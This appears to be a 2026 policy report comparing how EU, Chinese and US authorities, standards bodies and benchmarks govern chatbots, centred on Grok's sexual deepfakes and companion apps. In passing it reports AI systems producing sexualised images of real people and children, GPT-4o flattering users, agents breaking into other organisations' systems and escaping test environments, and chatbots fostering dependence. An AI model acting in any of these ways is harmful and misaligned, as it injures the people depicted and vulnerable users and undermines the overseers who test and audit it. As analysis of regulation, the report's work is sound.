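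The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify the "systemic risks" of their services and take steps to reduce them. The Commission is investigating whether X did this before it built Grok's features into the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). IT-Online reported that the Commission had already questioned X about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts by the chatbot that summer.

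X's own reports under the DSA give the Commission substantial evidence. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk" because X considered its controls adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X was wrong to leave it out. Her argument is convincing for the Grok account, which posts on X like any other account, but harder to make for the standalone app. If a company can decide which of its products to assess, the duty to assess risk achieves little, because the company has most reason to omit its riskiest product.

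The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks and giving researchers poor access to data. X has asked an EU court to annul that decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle sees such American pressure as part of what the Grok case will test.

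In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded on 16 January that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing. The letter was a formal warning and itself carried no penalty. He seems not to have sued by late November, because *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the suits those two states filed on 23 November as the first by any state. At least 30 other attorneys general had also written to xAI, asking it to delete the existing images and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*).

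Virginia and Oregon are suing under their consumer protection laws, making the same kind of deception claim that eight other states brought against OpenAI in October. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The defendants include SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now runs X and has renamed xAI "SpaceX Super Intelligence".

### What moved the company

The general restriction of 14 January came before several events that might otherwise explain it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images on 15 January (Complex). Bonta's letter followed on 16 January, and the Commission's investigation on 26 January. xAI may have anticipated some of these events, but it was not reacting to them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) dates California's investigation to 14 January itself, which would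 have left xAI only a few hours to respond.

The remaining possible causes of the restriction are the public outcry, the questions from Ofcom, the two Asian blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation, all of which came before it. Their effects cannot be told apart by timing, especially since news reports prompted the regulators to act and each official action produced more news. OPB describes the paywall as a response to the blocks and the investigations, but the paywall may have come before the blocks.

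The law very probably influenced at least xAI's decision to block Grok where the images were illegal. If xAI had been worried only about its reputation, it would have had little reason to apply different rules in different countries. The alleged gap in the standalone app fits this explanation, because Ofcom had no power over illegal images created there. But concern about publicity would explain the gap equally well, since people could make images in the app without the Grok account posting them publicly on X.

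Apple and Google could also have threatened to remove the apps from their stores, which would have cut xAI off from new users on most phones. Any such warning would probably have been private, so its influence is even harder to judge. The clearest example of a regulator changing X's conduct came when Ofcom raised a specific fault in the platform's age checks, which X fixed at once.

### Responsibility and free expression

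xAI's position is that the users who misuse Grok are responsible. X has promised to suspend them permanently and report illegal images to the police. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man who had been arrested, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material and explicit deepfakes, according to OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026). Two months later, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI itself. She alleges that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones (OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026)).

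Users who ask for such images deserve blame, but so does xAI, because its model made the images and the Grok account published them. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain even to request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but punishing users one at a time works poorly against a tool that produces 200,000 images a day.

Musk also objected that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", as quoted in Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. This is a weak defence of the images themselves. Users could still criticise or mock anyone in other ways under a rule against sexualised pictures of real people made without their consent, and few people would defend sexualised pictures of children as expression.

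The objection is stronger against blocking a whole service, because that also removes its lawful uses. Ofcom has acknowledged that a block could seriously affect freedom of expression and that the legal threshold for one is high. The objection also has some force against broad limits on editing pictures of public figures. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics identified more than 350 well-known people in Grok's images, about a third of them political figures. AI Forensics was worried about propaganda, but a filter that refused every altered picture of a politician would also block satire.

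## The European Union and China and their duties before release

Every authority that acted against Grok did so after xAI released the image editor. The European Union and China also impose duties that start before release. In the EU, the developer of a powerful model has to test it and report on it, but can launch it without anyone's permission. In China, a company has to file with the state before it opens a chatbot to the public.

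### The parts of the AI Act that reach chatbots

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest pre-release requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most chatbots, including companions, are not on the high-risk list, but three other parts of the law apply to them.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban would probably cover a companion chatbot designed to make a lonely teenager feel guilty for logging off. GPT-4o's flattery would be a harder case, because OpenAI could argue that it was not purposeful. The company had rewarded answers that users liked, but it had not wanted the flattery.

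Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The "provider" is the company that develops the chatbot and sells it under its own name, even if it rents the underlying model. Gao (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that providers must build the notice into the product. A shop that installs a ready-made chatbot can therefore leave this notice to its supplier.

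The third part covers general-purpose models, which most chatbots run on. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to Pubaffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most advanced models are presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

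The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they became law as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. The law did not delay the ban on manipulation or the chatbot notice.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
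| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |

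The December 2026 bans cover the kind of images Grok produced. They give European authorities a more direct legal basis than the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission had to ask whether X had assessed its risks.

### A code that developers helped to write

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate dangerous models but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail and is the EU's main experiment in co-regulation for chatbots. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part, and the large developers also had separate workshops. The Commission and the member states then endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply with the law.

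The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a developer completes a standard form about each model, shows it to the AI Office on request and gives parts of it to companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter requires, among other things, that the developer's web crawlers follow websites' machine-readable instructions to stay out.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A signatory has to:

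1. write a framework that defines how much risk it will accept;
2. test the model against that framework, normally with help from independent outside evaluators;
3. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold back the model if it is not;
4. send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release;
5. watch for serious incidents afterwards and report them.

This comes close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the AI Office does not have to approve the framework before the company launches a model.

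The last step, reporting serious incidents, may matter most for people who use chatbots in distress. A signatory that has good reason to think its model led to someone's death must tell the AI Office within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations and made them public by suing. Under the Code, the company should report a similar death in Europe to a regulator, but it first has to learn of the death and accept that its model may have played a part.

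The Code's definition of harmful manipulation suits chatbots less well. It covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, but not a chatbot that gradually draws one person into a delusion. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A company could reasonably conclude that emotional dependence among millions of users belongs in its assessment, but the Code does not require that conclusion.

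Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the legal duties behind it apply either way. A signatory can show that it complies with them by following the Code, and the AI Office may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, which usually means answering more questions.

About two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to meet the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

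xAI had signed the safety chapter about five months before Grok flooded X with sexualised images. The chapter, like xAI's own framework, is mostly concerned with much larger dangers.

### The first months of enforcement

For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

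The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have their documentation ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission did not say which companies had received them. In *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web put the number of companies at more than 30.

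The Commission later confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree over whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from "a company blog post". Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. If both accounts are right, the notice came too late to be of much use.

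These first cases concern hacking rather than conversations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used", which could include how a company looks for users in distress. The AI Office seems not to have fined anyone by early December 2026 and has announced no case under the ban on manipulation.

An ordinary user can do little more than complain. The AI Office has opened an online complaint form, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be the most productive, since the Meta leak and the accounts of OpenAI's staff both came from inside the companies. Unlike California's chatbot laws, the Act does not give an injured user a right to sue.

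National authorities share the enforcement work, and many were late in preparing for it. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

### Filing before a launch in China

China built its regulatory system in stages before it regulated AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists regulations on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, on synthetic media from January 2023 and on generative AI from August 2023. Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that each service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the state and undergo a security assessment. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

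The company does the assessment itself or hires someone else to, then submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through its provincial office. Officials can run their own tests before they accept the filing. A business that only builds on a model already on file completes a simpler registration.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 describes the tests. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and commercial violations. The chatbot answers at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%. A third has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects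 such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5%.

The third bank stops a company from evading the requirements by making its chatbot refuse every question that touches on politics, so the chatbot has to discuss those subjects in an acceptable way. The method is sound because a company has to reach a stated score in every area the state cares about, but before 2026 the state asked little about emotional dependence.

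### The rules on human-like services

The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 addressed that gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond controlling online content, and said much would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or practically every chatbot. The CAC and four other government departments issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

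The final version is narrower than the draft. It covers services that imitate a human personality and offer "continuous" emotional interaction, a word the draft did not include. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, sets out the main duties.

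- *Disclosure and breaks.* The company must make clear that users are talking to AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If it notices signs of dependence, it must display a prominent warning.
- *Dependence.* The chatbot may not pander to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. The company may not make addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service.
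- *Minors.* Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or a virtual relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. The company must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can receive alerts, block characters and limit spending.
- *Crisis.* If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
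- *Leaving.* The chatbot must stop when the user asks, and may not keep talking to hold them back. A company that closes a service must give notice in advance if it can.

China's draft rules required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide, according to BABL AI's *China Seeks Public Input on Draft Rules Governing Human-Like AI Chat*. The final rules require only "necessary measures", such as offering help. This change saves companies a lot of money, because human takeover requires trained staff at all hours. The new wording also leaves unclear whether an automated message with a helpline number is enough.

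China's duty to contact someone is stricter than California's rules because it covers adults as well as children. Most of a detector's alarms can be false, so a Chinese company that relied on a detector alone would call many families for no reason, and some adults would stop confiding in the chatbot. But as in California, the duty starts only when the company discovers a clear danger, so a company whose detector misses dangers has fewer calls to make.

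The rules also changed for older users. The draft would have banned chatbots from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final text drops that ban and calls for companies to guide elderly users and answer their requests for help.

Before launching such a service, or adding human-like features to an existing one, a company must assess its safety and report to the provincial CAC office. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers how the company recognises a crisis, users' ages, how long they use the service and how the company handled complaints. Researchers have asked OpenAI to release roughly the same data. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect the company in person. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse or remove any app that has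 not.

The fines go up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed, which a large company could easily pay. The regulator's power to shut the service down is the greater threat.

### What companies did before the deadline

The companies behind China's largest chatbots acted before the rules took effect. Tencent shut down custom characters in Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba did the same in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), so it moved the service instead of ending it.

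The rules had not required platforms to close the feature. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng and colleagues (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that the platforms closed it to be safe because users had created far too many characters to check one by one. She also considered unclear thresholds the greatest difficulty with the rules. Nobody has defined in numbers when a chatbot has "induced" dependence, or when a user's distress requires intervention. Companies that face a vague duty and a possible shutdown will tend to remove more than they have to.

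Some users lost companions they cared about, as Replika's users had in 2023. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) quotes people describing an "emotional void". Doubao gave 12 days' notice and kept the data until October, which was more considerate than Replika's overnight change.

Enforcement began before the new rules. In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign against misuse of AI, and its targets included companies that had not filed their models. By July the CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and custom chatbots. In September it reported about 2,400 more websites and apps. It described services whose characters had pornographic descriptions or produced content harmful to minors, and said officials had warned, fined, removed or closed those that refused to change.

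These totals measure how active the regulator was. Without knowing how many services officials examined, a reader cannot tell whether 14,000 is most of the offenders or a small share.

The closest thing to an independent test of compliance is an investigation by the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*. In April and May 2026, its reporters tried several companion apps. The apps' characters made sexual remarks, and one told a user who mentioned middle school that it was never too early for love. Anyone could skip the youth mode with one tap. After the newspaper published its findings, local officials had one app, EchoMe, removed from the app stores, and the operator of another, MoMood, suspended it. When the reporters checked again after 15 July, a third app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

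The reporters picked this handful of apps because they looked bad, so the results can't be used to judge the whole market. But the results show that an app could keep operating in breach after the rules took effect, despite the assessments and the checks by app stores. No comparable test of the European rules seems to exist yet.

### Who writes, who checks and who can look

| | European Union | China |
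|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | Independent experts, with developers and others taking part | The CAC, other ministries and a state standards committee |
| Who checks before launch | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The company, then provincial officials |
| Who checks afterwards | The AI Office and national authorities | The CAC's offices and app stores |
| What the public sees | Summaries of training content and, in some cases, of safety reports | A list of filed models, and totals from campaigns |
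| What happens to a company that refuses | A fine, or in extreme cases the withdrawal of its model | Removal from app stores or closure, with a small fine |

China checks more before launch than the EU does, and it checks the chatbot that people will use. The EU mostly examines the underlying model, which may behave quite differently once a company has given it a character and a memory and designed it to keep people talking. A small European companion app built on someone else's model must tell users that it is a machine and avoid banned manipulation, but it does not have to show anyone how it handles a suicidal user.

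European companies have more influence than Chinese companies over the details of their rules, and more ways to resist them. They took part in writing the Code, they can decline to sign it, and they can challenge a fine in court. The risk is that the Code mainly requires what the large developers were already willing to do. Chinese companies could comment on the draft of the companion rules, but the ministries made the final decisions.

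The public sees little in either system. In China, the CAC publishes the names of the models on file, and apps must display the filing number of the model they use. Users can at least check that a chatbot has been through the process, but only the company and the state see the scores. In Europe, developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to reduce risk.

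The two systems differ most in how far they protect the state's political interests. The first ban in China's companion rules covers content that endangers national security, incites subversion, spreads "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past) or violates core socialist values. The second covers encouraging suicide. Training data must also conform to core socialist values. Officials who review a company's crisis procedure therefore also review its political compliance, and can close a service for failing on either. The EU demands access to models and documents, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires chatbots to take a particular view of history.

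Political control also weakens the safety side of the Chinese system, because outside scrutiny depends on what journalists and academics may publish. *Southern Metropolis Daily* could expose sexualised characters because the state wanted them gone, but it could hardly print a similar test of how chatbots describe the state. Criticism of the rules' design is still published. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the companion rules define their subject poorly and leave it unclear which companies are responsible. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people by age alone, and propose taking a user's mental state into account. That would protect a 30-year-old having a psychotic episode, but only if companies collected even more intimate data about their users.

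## Industry standards, certificates and voluntary pledges

The European and Chinese rules are mandatory for every company they cover, but chatbot companies also submit to checks that no law requires. They pay for certification, let outsiders grade their models and sign public pledges. These arrangements can start quickly and apply in every country, but a company that does badly usually risks only its reputation.

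### What an ISO certificate covers

In December 2023, two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard under which Anthropic holds a certificate. To meet it, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, document its models and regularly review its performance. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification firm, which audits it in two stages, according to *The Compliance Atlas* (2026), a reference site on compliance. The auditors mainly read documents in the first stage, and in the second they check whether people work as the documents describe. Surveillance audits follow, and later recertification.

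A company decides which parts of its business to submit for certification. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that advises clients on AI, obtained its Canadian certificate for a "defined scope". Anyone who sees a certificate on a company's website therefore has to check whether it covers the chatbot.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges a company's processes, not its chatbot's answers. An auditor could have asked OpenAI why it had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. But the standard sets no limit on how much a chatbot may flatter people, so the auditor could not have failed the model on those grounds. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, notes more generally that ISO/IEC 42001 sets procedures but does not specify what to measure to show that a model's risks are acceptable.

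The company being certified pays the certifier. KPMG, for example, says its American firm hired Schellman, an accredited private certifier. An auditor who finds a serious fault can withhold the certificate until the company corrects it. The company can keep offering its chatbot in the meantime, and the public will not normally hear of the failed attempt.

### Grading answers to hazardous prompts

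MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark tests a chatbot's answers, which a certificate does not cover. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines 12 categories of hazard.

- *Physical hazards:* child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crimes.
- *Non-physical hazards:* defamation, hate, intellectual property, non-violent crimes and privacy.
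- *Contextual hazards:* sexual content, and specialised advice on financial, medical, legal or electoral matters.

For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. Keeping the test prompts private makes it harder for developers to train a model on them. A group of specialised models then classifies each answer as violating the written standard or not.

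All grades except the highest depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system, which combines the results of the two safest small models that anyone can download. A chatbot is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating answers as the reference, "Fair" if it gives one and a half to three times as many, "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. "Excellent" requires fewer than one violating answer in 1,000, which no system has achieved.

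On the scale printed in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a "Good" chatbot gives violating answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of deliberately hazardous prompts. Ordinary users would see far fewer violating answers, but a parent who read that a chatbot was "Good" on suicide and self-harm would probably not guess that it might fail on one in five hazardous prompts on those subjects.

The first English results covered 15 systems, most of them from 2024. Four were rated Very Good, including two Claude models, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good when a filter checked its output, so a business that builds on a model can make it noticeably safer or less safe. In the newest results, which add prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade than on the ordinary test. MLCommons did not name the systems, so these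 results are of little use to someone choosing a chatbot.

The benchmark misses much of what went wrong in the cases against chatbot companies. Each test is one prompt and one answer, so it can't detect safeguards that weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI's did. None of the 12 categories covers flattery or emotional dependence, and an earlier version of GPT-4o was graded Good. The rule on specialised advice penalises answers that lack a disclaimer, so a chatbot could pass if it gave the wrong voter registration deadline but added "please check with your election office".

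Developers can also keep their models out of published benchmark results. MLCommons' page of French results lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing, but their results do not appear because their makers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. The page names these models, whereas a certifier would not name a company that had failed. The page also warns that a good result does not prove a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness.

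Sponsors pay for the work. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with universities and civil society groups, among the organisations that have taken part in the working group. Developers know a lot about how models fail, so excluding them would probably make the test worse, but they also have an interest in which hazards the test covers and how strict the grades are.

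MLCommons plans to offer a testing service and a simple risk label for buyers. Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and KPMG back the plan. Developers would be able to run practice tests while tuning a model and take the official test afterwards. The practice tests would make models safer if developers fix the underlying faults, but would mostly improve the label if developers only tune the model to the style of the prompts.

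### Simulated users in crisis

Testing how a chatbot treats a suicidal person requires a whole conversation, and VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) generates such conversations automatically. One language model plays a user with a written background and a set level of suicide risk, and talks with the chatbot being tested. A second model scores the conversation against a guide that clinicians helped write, which covers matters such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and steered the user towards human help. The overall result combines the scores from many conversations.

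The method depends on the second model judging as a clinician would. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate simulated conversations and compared their ratings with the automated ones. They concluded that the results supported the test's reliability, although they had used an earlier version of the test and called for outside validation of later ones. Agreement with clinicians makes the scores believable for these conversations, but it does not show that real people in crisis talk like the simulated users, who may be more direct about their feelings.

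VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental health care company. Its co-founder, Adam Chekroud, co-wrote the validation study. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) announced the first results in February. The company has a commercial interest in how people judge general chatbots as a source of mental health support. But it published the test openly, so a developer that distrusts the results can rerun it, and it took comments for 60 days.

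A clinical test like this also covers only the conversation. A chatbot could score perfectly on VERA-MH even if the product's alerts to parents failed, as ChatGPT's alerts did on the Youth AI Safety Institute's new accounts.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AILuminate | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | How a company manages its AI work | Single answers to hazardous prompts | Conversations with simulated users at risk |
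| Who pays | The company seeking the certificate | MLCommons' sponsors | Spring Health developed it; anyone can run it |
| Who can fail | Companies that apply | Models whose makers do not opt out | Any chatbot that someone tests |
| What happens then | No certificate until the company fixes the fault | A low public grade, or an anonymous one in the newest test | Bad publicity, if the tester publishes |

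The bodies behind these standards, certificates and pledges cannot take a chatbot off the market. The main penalty is bad publicity, which developers can limit by disclosing little about their safety results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared the results that developers of seven leading models had reported on shared benchmarks. Almost all reported results for ability tests, such as mathematics and coding, but most entries for safety and responsibility tests were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety and responsibility tests.

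Stanford HAI notes that developers test for safety internally but rarely use tests that would let a reader compare companies. The same report describes INTIMA, an academic benchmark whose 368 prompts test how a model responds to someone seeking companionship. The four models tested encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. INTIMA addresses the complaints against companion apps more directly than anything in AILuminate, but no company has to run it.

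### What companies promised in 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The eight commitments included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the systems could and could not do. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards.

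Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments down into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

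A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that never described it would also score zero. Companies have sensible reasons not to publish the details of their security systems, but they had made this promise in public, and two years later the public could not tell whether most of them had kept it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet such commitments.

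### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, signed the Trump administration's two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models.

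1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

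It also had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced some. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House on them. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

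A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but the auditor's task is less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, which is close to what an ISO certifier does. The White House's December statement describes an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which suggests testing the models. An auditor who assessed only the controls could approve a well-run company whose chatbot still behaves badly.

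The Accord singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. That emphasis is understandable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. But the terms Mascellino reports do not mention children, people in distress or emotional dependence. A signatory could include these under "alignment", meaning whether a model behaves as intended, or leave them out.

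The company also chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The board can serve as a forum under Bovens's definition because it can question and replace managers, but it is a weak forum where the chief executive controls it. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. None of the reported terms requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

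Six companies signed the Accord, fewer than made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not signatories to the Accord. No company whose main business is companion chatbots is a signatory either.

### Scoring the companies from public evidence

Other outsiders have tried to judge companies without their cooperation. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) used three methods to compare what Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek wrote about responsible AI with how their chatbots described it.

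On its website, Google discussed responsible AI at length, while OpenAI and xAI wrote mainly about safety on theirs. DeepSeek's American site did not mention the subject. None of the four companies explained on its site how its principles shaped the design of its chatbot, or named anyone on the staff, in management or on the board who was accountable for responsible AI.

The researchers then counted words such as "safety", "fair" and "accountable" in the companies' technical documents and found 391 in about 98,000 words, or 0.4%. Nearly half were forms of "safety", and "human rights" never appeared. They left xAI out of this count because it had not yet published a technical document. Finally, they asked each chatbot how its developer had trained it to respect users' rights, fairness and democratic values, and received broad answers with few concrete examples.

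The word count is the weakest part of the study. A company can use the word "fair" often and still treat people badly, or build a careful crisis protocol without using any of the counted words. For GPT-4o, Aaronson and Moreno counted words in the report on GPT-4, an older model. The chatbots' replies are not much better as evidence, because a model's statements about its own training are unreliable. GPT-4o replied that OpenAI had added a "Double Check with Web" feature after complaints, and the study does not check whether the feature existed. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots only predict likely words, but believe the answers still reflect what developers prioritised in training. They also acknowledge that four companies may not represent the industry.

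The missing names are the study's most useful finding because anyone can confirm that they are missing by reading the websites. A parent who discovers that a chatbot is encouraging a child to self-harm can fill in a complaint form but cannot find out who is responsible for the problem. Naming someone would take a company almost no effort and would make it harder for the company to claim later that responsibility was spread among many teams.

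The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on experts' judgement instead of word counts. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and accountability. They used public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. The final grades are averages of the experts' grades.

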